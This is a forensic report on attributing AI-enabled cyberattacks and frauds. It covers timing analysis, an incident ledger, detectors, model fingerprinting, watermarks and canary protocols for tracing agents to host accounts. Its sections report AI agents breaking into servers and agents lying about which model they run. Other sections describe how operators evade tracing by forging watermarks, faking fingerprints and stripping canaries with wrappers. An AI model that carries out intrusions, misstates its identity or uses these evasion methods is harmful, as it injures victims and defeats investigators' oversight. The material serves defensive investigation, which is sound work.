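Investigators can also test whether a visitor reads what it finds. Amazon ran a decoy server offering made-up tools, some of which appeared to provide login details for its cloud. Faisal (2026), in *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes*, reports that a visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, picked the one that returned credentials. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, about one every eight seconds. No existing script could have known these tools,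 but a simple program that searched for the word "credentials" could have made the same choice. The varied actions that followed are therefore better evidence of AI than the quick decision.

An attacker's mistakes can also suggest that AI was involved. In another AWS intrusion, which the security company Sysdig investigated, the attacker tried to use cloud accounts that didn't exist, some with numbers made of ascending or descending digits. Language models do invent plausible details, but a careless person could also have copied a number from Amazon's documentation, which uses similar ones as placeholders. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* therefore goes a little too far in treating these attempts as confirmation that AI was in charge.

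### A ransomware attack that was partly human

Bitdefender's investigation shows that an analyst can learn a lot from timing without access to the attacker's machine. In September 2026, someone working with the 3AM ransomware group broke into a school in the UK and used it to reach others. Baciu noticed that the commands came at two different rhythms.

On 13 September the attacker ran a command, then repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker tried a version with one small change 49 seconds after that, and a complete rewrite for a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. A person would normally need longer to rewrite a command than to repeat it, but across nine retries the delay stayed between 40 and 101 seconds however large the change was.

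Moving on to a new task took longer. Before the retries, simpler commands had arrived two to sixteen minutes apart, about how long a person might take to read the output and decide what to do next. Bitdefender concluded that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. The content of one command fitted this, as it tried to contact a backup program using a port and login method that don't match the manufacturer's documentation, a typical error for a model working from memory.

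Nine retries is a small sample, and an experienced attacker with a folder of prepared alternatives could also have switched tools in 47 seconds. The combination of steady timing, model-like errors and labelled output makes that explanation less likely. Bitdefender couldn't say which model was involved or where it ran. It also couldn't rule out that a person was copying commands between a chatbot and the victim's network, in which case AI was still involved but there was no agent to shut down.

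These retries are much better evidence of a language model than Elastic's burst, even though the gaps between the retries were more than ten thousand times longer than those in the burst.

### How good the evidence is across 289 attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public ledger at hackingincidents.ai, gives the most useful overview of the evidence. It lists cyberattacks since January 2023 in which somebody has stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. On 17 November 2026 it contained 289 attacks, each with one of three grades.

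| Grade | Attacks | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The model's provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that AI was used, with evidence such as provider records, recovered prompts, a recording or malware that calls a model |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as model-written code or comments |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim |

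About half of the cases have the best grade, "confirmed", but that doesn't mean anyone else has checked them. For 201 of the 289 attacks, the ledger lists only one independent publisher, and for another 31 it relies entirely on an incident database. The reports name a model in 119 cases (41%), so even when someone has investigated an attack and written it up, the public usually doesn't learn which model was involved.

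The yearly totals rise from 27 in 2024 to 80 in 2025 and 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The ledger also records whether the AI carried out any of the attack wholly or partly on its own. It did so in none of the 2024 cases, 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases.

Some of this growth is surely real, given how much better the agents have become. But the ledger, by its own account, counts published reports rather than attacks. Security firms are now looking for AI and have a commercial reason to announce when they find it. Anthropic says it publishes its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Attackers who leave their servers open are easy to study, while those who run a model privately and remove the evidence may never appear in the ledger. Governments therefore can't use the ledger's figures to work out what share of attacks involve AI, or how often investigators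 miss it.

### Harms that leave no trace of AI at the scene

Unlike a break-in, which leaves logs, a call from a cloned voice may leave no evidence except the victim's memory of it. The ledger includes such frauds, and it grades three 2024 attempts to imitate a chief executive's voice differently: confirmed for LastPass, strong for Wiz and suspected for Ferrari. The grades reflect the evidence that somebody preserved and published, so Ferrari's lower grade doesn't mean that AI was less likely to have been involved. The most useful thing a bank or police call handler can do is ask victims at once for any voicemail or recording.

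Synthetic video is more likely to leave a file, but a live video call often doesn't. After a fake video meeting was used to defraud the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong, a case the ledger grades as confirmed, investigators could at least ask the real executives whether they had been on the call. Their answers show that someone impersonated them. Investigators need further evidence, such as a recording or the fraudster's software, to show that AI produced the faces.

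Investigators can learn very little from one mass-produced message. A large collection may show the same argument in hundreds of slightly different wordings, but human copywriters and simple templates can also produce that pattern. Investigators usually learn more from the accounts that posted the messages and from the records of the company whose model may have written them.

AI involvement is hardest to detect in biological attacks. If an attacker had asked a model for help with planning, the patients and samples would look the same as if the advice had come from a textbook or a colleague. Any evidence of AI would be on the suspect's devices or in the model host's records. In a case like the alleged ricin plot in India, investigators should therefore ask the main hosts to search their records before ruling AI out.

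### How accurate are detectors?

When investigators have a text, recording or video, they can run it through software that estimates whether AI made it. Accuracy varies widely with the material. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven text detectors on English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer products can do far better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas found that the best commercial detector they tested rarely mistook human writing for AI writing, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. Detection is harder for short messages, which make up much of what fraud investigators examine.

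Deepfake detectors tend to do well on the test collections that researchers build and much worse on real cases. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than in earlier tests. Commercial detectors did better but still did worse than human forensic analysts. Generators have improved since then, so an investigator should ask for a detector's error rate on current fakes.

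Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a fraud desk receives 1,000 recorded calls, 20 of which contain a cloned voice, and its detector catches 90% of the clones but wrongly flags 5% of the real voices. It will flag 18 clones and 49 real voices, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms will be false.

The same detector is much more useful for the several hundred calls from a "grandchild" on a Monday morning. If all the callers were human, it should flag about 5% of the recordings. If it flags 80%, chance can't explain the result. Poor phone lines might, because compression can cause the detector to flag real voices. The desk can check this in a few minutes by running the detector on ordinary calls recorded over the same lines.

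## Can a model be identified from its outputs?

Once responders are fairly sure that AI was involved, they need to identify the model so that they know which developer to call. Often they have only what the model produced, such as a scam script, a batch of fake news articles or a log of commands. A language model's characteristic wording and layout can serve as a fingerprint. Pang et al. (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, distinguish methods that look for such patterns after the fact from methods that rely on a signal planted beforehand, such as a watermark.

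In good test conditions, the best of these methods are right more than 90% of the time. They do much worse on short or edited text and on models the investigators have never seen, and incidents often involve both.

### Recognising a model from text it has already written

To recognise a model without querying it, researchers train a classifier (a program that learns to sort examples into groups) on texts from many known models. Given a new text, the classifier returns the most likely source among those models.

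Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, built ATLAS, a system that identifies which model family wrote a text. They gave the same writing tasks to models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) and collected about 150,000 training texts. They then adapted a small open-weight model separately to each family's texts, which produced five versions, each good at predicting how one family writes. For each token (a word or part of a word) in a new text, ATLAS compares the probabilities that the five versions assign to it. It attributes the text to the family whose version predicts it best. ATLAS caps the influence of each token so that one unusual word can't decide the result.

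In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) studied 19 models using about 800 prompts. In their main test, a classifier chose among eight models, one from each family. They then removed clues such as formatting and punctuation in stages, and had another model paraphrase the texts. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (2026) reports an experiment with seven models and several kinds of rewriting.

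| What the classifier had to identify | Correct | By guessing | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and model versions | 99.7% | 20% | Ko and colleagues |
| New subjects, with instructions to write in character | 98% | 20% | Ko and colleagues |
| Newer versions of the same families | 84% | 20% | Ko and colleagues |
| New subjects, instructions and versions together | 74% | 20% | Ko and colleagues |
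| Text translated into another language and back | 97% | 14% | *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* |
| Paraphrased text | 53% | 14% | *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* |
| Text rewritten in another style | 29% | 14% | *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* |
| Unaltered text | 81% | 12.5% | Modarres and colleagues |
| Paraphrased text without formatting or punctuation | 56% | 12.5% | Modarres and colleagues |
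| The first 50 words of such a text | 22% | 12.5% | Modarres and colleagues |

Much of the gap between 99.7% and 81% on unaltered text probably comes from the amount of training data, since ATLAS was trained on about 30,000 texts per family.

Changing the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) did little to hide the source. New versions were a bigger problem, so a forensic laboratory would have to update its collection whenever a developer releases a model. The collection wouldn't need to be large, since ATLAS still correctly attributed 80% of the texts from newer versions with only 1,000 training texts per family.

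Rewriting removes more of the evidence of which model wrote a text, and a fraudster can have a second model restyle the text in seconds. In the seven-model experiment, though, the rewritten texts remained distinguishable from one collection of human writing. So investigators may still be able to show that AI wrote a text when they can no longer tell which model did.

Accuracy also depends on how freely the model could write. On prompts it hadn't trained on, Modarres and colleagues' classifier was right for 95% of arguments and pieces of advice, but only 36% of texts that a model had rewritten from an original. An agent that improvises its calls to pensioners should therefore be easier to recognise than one that rewords a fixed script.

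Several hundred calls can make up for weak evidence in each one. Suppose the classifier chooses among eight models and is right half the time. Out of 300 transcripts, it will attribute about 150 to the true model and, if its errors are spread evenly, about 21 to each of the others. But the errors may all favour the same wrong model, and then more transcripts make the wrong answer look more convincing.

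This can easily happen if the true model isn't among the candidates. Ko and colleagues tested a version of ATLAS whose only candidates were GPT, Claude and Gemini on texts from other developers' models. It attributed 91% of the texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GPT. It attributed 94% of the texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo to Claude, along with 85% of those from both Kimi-K2.6 and GLM 5.2. It could also reject a text that didn't resemble any of the three families, but it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts from each of the widely used models in this test. An officer relying on this version might have contacted Anthropic about a fraud committed with a Chinese model.

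This kind of resemblance can arise through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another model, called the teacher. ATLAS identified the correct teacher for all six distilled models whose teachers were publicly known. Ko and colleagues don't assume that the Chinese models were distilled, and responders shouldn't either. Responders should make sure the classifier's collection includes these models.

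### Questioning a system that still answers

If the suspect system is still running, investigators can choose the prompts it receives. *LLMmap* (2024), by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, introduced this approach for language models. The method sends an application eight questions, including some that ask which model it is, and a classifier compares the set of answers with those of known models. It correctly identified more than 95% of systems across 42 model versions. A false or evasive answer can still help, because different models evade in different ways.

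*Model Equality Testing*, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), addresses the narrower question of whether a service is running the model it advertises. An investigator sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures the statistical distance between the two batches of answers. If two batches from the same model would rarely differ by that much, the service is probably running something else. In 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 didn't match the models Meta had released.

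This test would be useful in a case like the attacks on government targets in Brazil and Colombia, where the attackers reached Claude Opus 4.8 through a proxy service in China. A proxy can pass requests to a cheaper model without telling its customers, so the model's name in the attackers' settings doesn't prove which model they were using.

A service's safety filter may block fixed questions, and a long system prompt can change the answers a lot. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) instead starts with ordinary questions about whatever the service does, so a shopping assistant might get a question about comparing products. It then uses the service's answers to test the candidate models, comparing how each one answers the same question, continues the service's answer and handles a follow-up.

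In tests with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time, 32.5 percentage points more often than the baseline Li and colleagues used. It ranked the right model in the top five 92.1% of the time. At triage, a shortlist of five may be more useful than a single answer, since an officer can call five developers in a morning.

A dishonest host can fake a model's fingerprint. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) describe a provider that charges for a strong model but serves a weak one tuned to imitate it. They prove that a weak model can't imitate a much stronger one on every input if retraining is limited. However, an auditor asks only a limited number of questions and usually checks the answers with a simple classifier, and the paper's tuned models consistently passed such checks.

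Hiding a fingerprint seems harder for an attacker who doesn't know the details of the test. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) presents a method that identifies a model by which of two words it prefers in response to special prompts. Attackers who knew the exact prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely, but the method still caught nearly all of the suspect models when attackers knew only the general idea.

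Investigators should therefore keep their exact questions secret and also vary the kind of question they ask. Secrecy alone isn't enough, because the provider imagined by Zhang and colleagues doesn't know the exact questions, only the kind the auditor asks.

A developer can also train a model to give a secret answer to a secret question. These planted pairs are mainly useful for identifying open-weight models that someone is serving without permission. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines how well they work when a malicious host controls the model. If investigators can obtain the model file, they can compare the weights directly, which is usually stronger evidence than any set of answers.

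### Watermarks and signed credentials

A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer or host adds to a model's output so that a detector can find it. The best-known method for text is the green-list scheme, from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023).

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token from a vocabulary of many thousands. Before each choice, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then slightly raises the probability of every green token, so the model picks green tokens more often when several words would do equally well. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

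If γ (gamma) is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, a text without the watermark should have about that share of green tokens by chance. For a text of T tokens, s of them green, the test is:

z = (s − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is the surplus of green tokens over the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much the green-token count normally varies. In a text of 200 tokens, with half the vocabulary on the green list, chance would give about 100 green tokens. If the text has 130, the surplus is 30. The standard deviation is √50, or about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. About one in 100,000 texts without the watermark would score that high.

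That is strong evidence about one text that investigators already had reason to suspect. But a platform that scans a million unwatermarked texts with the same threshold should expect about ten false alarms. It can bring the expected number below one by requiring 136 green tokens instead of 130, but it would then miss more watermarked texts.

Detection is much harder in short texts. For a 50-token text with 65% green tokens, as in the example, z falls to about 2.1, and about one in 60 texts would score that high by chance alone. The calculation also treats each token as a separate trial, so a detector should count a repeated phrase only once.

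Paraphrasing weakens a watermark but doesn't necessarily destroy it. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that after people heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. A long report contains enough text for this, but few scam messages come close.

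Forgery is more worrying for attribution, because it could lead responders to blame an innocent company. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024) forged a watermark with a success rate above 80% for less than $50. They learned enough about its hidden rules to do this just by querying the model.

Google's SynthID is the main example of a watermark in large-scale use. Its text version chooses among likely tokens by running a tournament whose outcome depends partly on a secret key. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024), Dathathri, See and colleagues reported a live test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini, in which users' ratings showed no loss of quality. Google also uses SynthID for images, audio and video, and in 2025 it began giving outsiders access to a detector. A positive result points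 to a generator that uses SynthID, but content without the watermark could still come from another developer's model, or from an open-weight model whose user left the watermark off.

Content credentials are signed records attached to files, in a format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. The software that makes an image records which tool made it, adds a checksum of the file and signs the record with a private key. Anyone can check the signature, and if the file has been altered, it no longer matches the checksum. OpenAI has attached these credentials to its generated images since 2024, and some cameras and phones add them to photographs.

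Valid credentials are good evidence because a forger would need a trusted signing key. But they are easily lost, since a screenshot doesn't copy them and many websites remove them on upload. Responders should therefore try to get the original file, and shouldn't draw any conclusion from missing credentials. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic output in a machine-readable form, which should make both kinds of signal more common, but criminals who run their own models are unlikely to comply.

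### Is it impossible in principle?

Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (2024) that no amount of output may be enough to single out a model. They treat each model as the set of all texts it could produce. If two models could both have produced every text in evidence, the evidence can't rule out either one. The sets for large models overlap a great deal, because almost any of these models will write almost anything with the right prompt.

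The proof uses a framework from the theory of language learning. An investigator receives an endless sequence of texts in which everything the model could produce appears at least once. The investigator must eventually settle on the right model and never change the answer. The result depends on how many candidates there are and on whether the models differ in what they can produce or only in how often they produce it.

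| | Models differ in what they can produce | Models may differ only in how often they produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number of candidates | Identification is possible | Identification can fail, even with two |
| Unlimited number of candidates | Identification can fail | Identification can fail |

With unlimited candidates, another model always fits, since someone could have fine-tuned one to produce exactly the texts seen so far. Cebrian and colleagues' new result is that identification can fail even with only two candidates. In their example, both models write strings of a single repeated letter (x, xx, xxx and so on). Both can produce every length, but the second model favors odd lengths more strongly. An adversary who controls the order could show the investigator each length exactly once, and the sequence would be the same for both models.

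The result depends mostly on that assumption. If the investigator sees strings as often as the model produces them, the two models are easy to tell apart. By the paper's formulas, the first model produces an odd-length string half the time and the second does so five times out of six. A sample of 100 strings would contain about 50 odd-length ones if it came from the first model and about 83 if it came from the second, so an investigator who counted them would choose the wrong model less than once in a thousand times. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that natural frequencies could reveal the difference.

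How realistic the adversary is depends on the incident. Someone running a propaganda campaign can generate ten versions of every post and publish only those that resemble the output of another company's model. An agent that breaks into a network usually executes its commands as it writes them, so the victim sees something much closer to an unfiltered sample of the model's output.

The proof also requires eventual certainty, while an officer deciding whom to call needs only a ranked list of candidates. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) treats attribution as a statistical test of whether a set of samples came from one model's distribution or another's, using models that write code as its example. The impossibility result doesn't rule out a probable answer of this kind, but what responders may do with it depends on the prior odds and on how serious a mistake would be.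 The test requires looking up how probable a given text is under a model, which commercial hosts don't always allow.

Cebrian and colleagues' second argument is based on the number of candidate models. They counted 359 language models and 112 datasets in a public catalogue in January 2025. Fine-tuning each open model on any one of the datasets would produce more than 30,000 possible variants, a number that has been doubling about every six months. A follow-up, *The LLM Attribution Crisis* (2025), estimates that attributing a year of American AI output would take 200 years of continuous supercomputing.

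Responders only have to attribute the outputs involved in an incident, not a country's entire output. Cebrian and colleagues estimate that comparing one text of 100,000 tokens with every known model would take minutes on the fastest supercomputer. Many of the 30,000 variants are also combinations that nobody has built, and responders rarely need to tell close relatives apart. If the evidence points to some variant of Llama, they know that the model is open-weight and that there may be no host to contact.

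### Commands, clicks and code

Most of this research uses prose, but a break-in leaves mainly commands, code and network traffic. A command gives a model much less room for style than an essay does, and it is also harder to watermark because there may be only one sensible next token. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes newer schemes that plant a signal in an agent's choices instead, for example by favouring one of two equivalent ways to use a tool. These schemes would help only if the attacker's model had one switched on.

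*Trace*, by Ediga and Chattopadhyay (2026), uses the data closest to the evidence in a real intrusion. It identified the right model family in 98% of sessions from the shell commands that agents ran on a decoy server. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) point out that the test covered only seven candidate models, one from each family, and a single scenario.

The harness shapes what an agent does, which makes the underlying model harder to recognise. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and timing of agents running on 14 models as they looked up facts and shopped online. When all the agents used the same harness, a classifier scored up to 96% on a measure that counts both missed and false identifications. It did little better than guessing when the agents switched to a harness it hadn't seen. Training the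 classifier on both harnesses raised its score to 74–81%.

The classifier also needed a lot of actions to analyze. Its average score was 27% after 10 actions and 72% after 100. That would be a problem when investigating a short scam, but not an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face.

Investigators can identify a model more accurately if they can give the agent tasks. Wang and colleagues observe whether a coding agent checks its own edits, how it recovers from a temporary failure and what it does when a test contradicts the instructions. Their method distinguished 24 models with 91% to 99% accuracy, using separate reference data for each of three harnesses. When they added models with no reference data, accuracy averaged over known and unknown models fell to about 80%. *AgentTrace* (2026) similarly gives an agent awkward strings to copy into a tool and studies how it repairs the resulting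 errors. Both methods suit auditors better than victims, because an attacking agent doesn't take instructions from its victims.

Pasquini and colleagues got around this by making answering questions part of the break-in. They built decoy services that appear to offer valuable credentials but require information first. One decoy requires the connecting model's name, as though this were a routine part of the connection, along with short pieces of writing, such as a note on how to undo a planned change. In tests with 15 models, two of the decoys identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs.

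Most of that accuracy came from agents stating their model's name. The writing alone identified the right model in only about half of the runs, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers told agents to lie, the agents gave the false name in 92% of runs, but the classifier still identified the true model from the writing in 77%. The 77% figure is probably optimistic, because this test used only six models on one task, and the classifier already had samples from all of them.

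Agents also gave false names without any instruction to lie. Nearly half of the roughly 17,000 names in the main tests were wrong. Agents running on 13 of the 15 models gave the name of the same retired Claude model, perhaps because it is common in training data. One agent running on Grok 4.6 first gave its model as GPT-4o and used 41 different names. So if investigators find a model's name in an ordinary server log, they should treat it as a lead, not an identification. Pasquini and colleagues got good results by discarding the names that agents often give falsely and taking the first one left.

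Other decoys can identify the harness, which would help investigators choose the right reference data. Harnesses differ in which passwords they hide from the model, how long they let a slow command run and whether they carry out several commands at once. A decoy that tested for these differences correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. Network and browser fingerprints can also help. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) uses them to distinguish the software frameworks behind web agents.

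A decoy works only if somebody installs it before the attack. Pasquini and colleagues have published their code, and the few decoys they put on the open internet have already recorded real attacks. In one, the agent was running DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which had been in the tests.

The code that attackers leave behind may also contain clues to which model wrote it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines 33,580 code changes that five coding agents proposed to software projects. But identifying the agent may not identify the model, because one agent may run on several models. An attacker's code may also look quite different from ordinary software contributions.

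Agents sometimes behave so uniformly that their actions identify a campaign but not who is behind it. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) recorded 2,400 sessions in which agents attacked a decoy industrial controller. Every agent read data before changing anything, and about nine in ten of their write commands used the same number. The records alone were enough to work out the agents' methods and software tools, but the names of the operators and their organisations were made up, such as "Example Organization".

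Agents can also copy someone else's methods. In *Synthetic APTs* (2026), researchers told agents to imitate well-known hacking groups. When the agents got far into a network, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. Investigators who identify attackers by their methods could therefore blame the wrong group.

In July, Hugging Face had about 17,600 recorded actions, far more than most of these methods need. However, the model that carried out the main attack was an internal OpenAI prototype, so no outside laboratory could have had samples of its output. A classifier might still have detected a resemblance to other GPT models, as ATLAS usually does with new versions. Even a weak match would have given Hugging Face a reason to ask OpenAI to search its transcripts on 16 July. But ATLAS works on prose, and *Trace* doesn't show whether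 a new model's commands resemble those of its predecessors, because it tested only one model from each family.

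## Can harmful activity be traced to an account at an AI company?

Even when responders know which company hosts an agent's model, millions of accounts may be using that model. Because of the observability gap, the company can't look up "the agent that phoned the pensioners". Responders have to give it something to search for that appears in both the incident and the logs.

In the Hugging Face case, stolen credentials and a server's name happened to provide this link. Chocron and colleagues want investigators to be able to create one deliberately by planting a canary, a distinctive piece of content, where the suspect agent will read it. The agent sends what it reads to its model, so a copy of the canary ends up in the host's logs, under the customer's account.

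### How the canary protocol works

The protocol involves five parties: the agent, its operator, the host of its model, the victim and an authority. The authority, such as a police force, registers with the host in advance so that the host can check and audit its requests. Victims report to the authority and can't ask for a search themselves. This limits the host's workload and makes it harder for a stalker, for example, to use the system to identify someone.

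If the police used the protocol on the fake grandchildren, it would work like this:

1. An officer answers a pensioner's phone. When the agent calls, the officer works several prepared details into the conversation and notes the time.
2. The police send the details and the time to each host that might be running the model.
3. Each host searches only the sessions that were active around that time.
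4. A host that finds a match can warn or suspend the customer itself, or give the account information to the police where the law allows. If several sessions match, the host's staff review a ranked shortlist.

This works because the agent talks to whoever answers. An agent moving through a company's network doesn't hold conversations, so investigators have to leave canaries where they expect it to go. That is easiest when the agent keeps returning to the same place or follows an obvious sequence, such as a staff list in alphabetical order. An agent that just tends to target hospitals is much harder to anticipate, because investigators don't know which hospital it will target next. Investigators also attach a trigger to the planted file or page to record when the agent opens it.

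A passage the agent has already read can also serve as a canary if it is long enough. If a pensioner kept the text messages they exchanged with the fraudster, the police can ask hosts to search any logs that still exist for what the pensioner wrote.

### Exact strings and meanings

The simplest canary is an exact string, such as a random code or an invented file name, which the host can find with a text search. A long random code will almost never appear in anyone else's session, so one is enough. An exact string should work well when the operator isn't trying to hide, such as when a faulty agent is flooding a website with requests.

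An operator who expects canaries can put a wrapper (a filtering program) between the outside world and the model. The wrapper might delete unfamiliar codes or have a second model paraphrase everything. A phone call can also garble a code by accident, since speech recognition may transcribe it in several ways.

Chocron and colleagues therefore also use canaries based on meaning or style, which can survive rewording. The officer on the phone might play a pensioner who gives every sum to the penny, names the street where everything happened and uses bits of Latin. Few callers have all of these habits, though none is rare on its own. The host needs a classifier trained to recognise each habit, so investigators can choose only habits for which the host already has a classifier.

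The operator can't remove these features without making the agent less effective, because the agent needs much of the same information. A fraudster's agent has to respond to what frightens a pensioner and to the story the pensioner tells. If the wrapper removes those details, the agent's replies stop making sense. The operator also doesn't know which calls the police are answering, so the wrapper has to remove those details from every call. The wrapper has to keep some exact strings too, since an agent can't open a file without its name.

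Investigators can make evasion harder by drawing the features at random. Suppose the list has n features, the investigators use k of them, and the host reports any session in which it finds at least m. An operator who knows the list but not the draw, and who manages to remove s of the n features completely, escapes with probability

P = Σ C(s, j) × C(n − s, k − j) / C(n, k), summed over j from k − m + 1 to k

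where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The following values are for a list of 28 features, of which investigators use seven, as in some of the paper's tests.

| Features the operator removes | Chance of escape if the host requires 3 matches | If it requires 5 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 28 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 14 of 28 | 19% | 81% |
| 21 of 28 | 78% | 99.6% |

The operator would have to remove 24 of the 28 features to be certain of escaping a host that requires five matches, but removing half of them would usually be enough. The host can make escape less likely by requiring fewer matches, but it would then get more false matches.

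### How well canaries survived in tests

Chocron and colleagues tested canaries in three settings. A language model wrote the chats and forum threads, based on 21 harmless scenarios and 21 malicious ones. For the web tests, the team took 10,000 real pages and added features such as countdown banners and low-stock warnings to some of them. In the hacking tests, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open-weight model, attacked 15 practice websites. The hacking figures in the table come from a revised version of the paper, which added a wrapper that is given the list of features and is designed to change each feature into a different one.

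| Setting and canary | What the wrapper did | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, one exact string | Nothing | Nearly 100% | Nearly 0% |
| Chat, one exact string | Paraphrased | About 20% | Nearly 0% |
| Chat, at least 7 of 20 speech habits | Nothing | Nearly 100% | About 1% |
| Chat, at least 7 of 20 speech habits | Paraphrased | Over 97% | About 1% |
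| Web page, at least 3 of 5 layout features | Nothing | Nearly 100% | None in about 7,000 |
| Web page, at least 3 of 5 layout features | Paraphrased | 82% | None in about 7,000 |
| Hacking, at least 5 of 7 website features | Nothing | 100% | 3.8% |
| Hacking, at least 5 of 7 website features | Paraphrased | 97% | Not measured |
| Hacking, at least 5 of 7 website features | Replaced listed features | 84% | Not measured |

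Paraphrasing destroyed most of the exact strings in the chats, even though the team had told the wrapper to keep reference codes unchanged. On web pages, exact strings can disappear even without a hostile wrapper, because many agents strip a page down before the model reads it. This often removed strings hidden in the page's code, but strings in the visible text survived more than 60% of the time even in the harshest case.

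The meaning-based canaries did much better, though the hacking results are probably somewhat too favorable. The team measured false matches on only 150 sessions and acknowledges that it chose the detector's sensitivity after seeing the results. Features that conveyed what a site was for, such as a charity or a small local business, survived best. A wrapper could more easily remove the formal tone of a university's site.

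The best evidence that filtering hurts the agent comes from a hacking test with exact strings. The agent succeeded in 23 of 45 attempts (51%) without a wrapper, but in only four (9%) with a wrapper that searched for canaries. Even with the wrapper, 77% of the canaries in file names still reached the model.

It is less clear how much removing meaning-based canaries hurts the agent's performance. In the original hacking test, paraphrasing reduced the agent's success rate from 42% to 31%. In the revised tests, the success rate varied a lot even without a wrapper. It was 46% on unmarked sites, 50% on sites with three planted features and 21% on sites with five. These results are too noisy to show precisely how much the filtering reduced success.

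An operator could also make the agent skip any page that shows at least five of the 28 features. At the sensitivity the team chose, the agent would have skipped 63% of ordinary pages.

A more capable model might work better as a wrapper, removing the canaries while keeping what the agent needs. But unless the operator can run that model privately, its host's logs will contain the original canaries.

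### Finding one session in a two-minute window

A host can't search everything it has stored, so the time of the canary matters almost as much as its content. Suppose a host handles a billion model calls a day. A two-minute window contains about 1.4 million of them. If six independent features each match by chance one time in ten, all six will match in one call in a million, which leaves about 1.4 false candidates on average. With eight such features, the average falls to about 0.014, or one false candidate about every 70 searches.

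This assumes that every feature survives. If the host allows for losses by accepting any six of the eight features, the expected number of false candidates rises to about 33. The example also treats each call as a separate session, but sessions often include several calls, so the real number of candidates should be lower.

At this scale, false-match rates that look excellent in a laboratory can be far too high. In a search of 1.4 million sessions, the 1% rate from the chat tests would produce about 14,000 false matches. The test on 7,000 web pages did better, with no false matches, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate that would produce up to about 600 in the same search.

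The revised paper's hardest chat test used nine speech habits, each of which the detector wrongly reported in 0.5% of ordinary conversations. Against the wrapper that knew the list, a host requiring two matches found 92% of the marked chats. If the errors are independent, it would also get about 1,200 false candidates in the two-minute window. Requiring four matches would reduce that to about 0.1, but the host would find only 47% of the marked chats.

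The errors may not be independent, since someone who writes like a lawyer may both use Latin and cite authorities. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that you can't tell how often features occur together from how common each one is. A host would have to measure those combinations in its own traffic before relying on a match.

Investigators can also repeat the test. Suppose the police answer three calls, using a different set of features in each, and 1% of accounts match each call by chance. Even if all 1.4 million candidates belonged to separate accounts that were active during every call, investigators would expect only one or two innocent accounts to match all three. An account that runs thousands of agents at once would match by chance more often, so the host should adjust for its size.

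The team timed its search for exact strings on at most 13,000 sessions, about a hundredth of the number in the example. Search time grew in proportion to the number of sessions, and a host can divide the work among many machines, so a larger search looks practical. Searching by meaning requires more preparation because the host must already have kept the data its classifier needs.

### When the search finds nothing, or the wrong person

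Investigators can plant a canary only while the agent is active and within reach. Hugging Face had shut the agents out before it announced the intrusion, so planting new canaries on its systems after the announcement would have achieved nothing. Investigators could still have searched for text the agents had already read.

Responders also have to guess which hosts to ask. A model fingerprint can shorten the list, and the police can send the same request to several hosts at once. But if every host finds nothing, the responders may not have asked the right host, a wrapper may have removed the canary, logs may be missing, or the model may have run on the operator's own machines. Responders shouldn't treat an empty search as evidence that no AI was involved.

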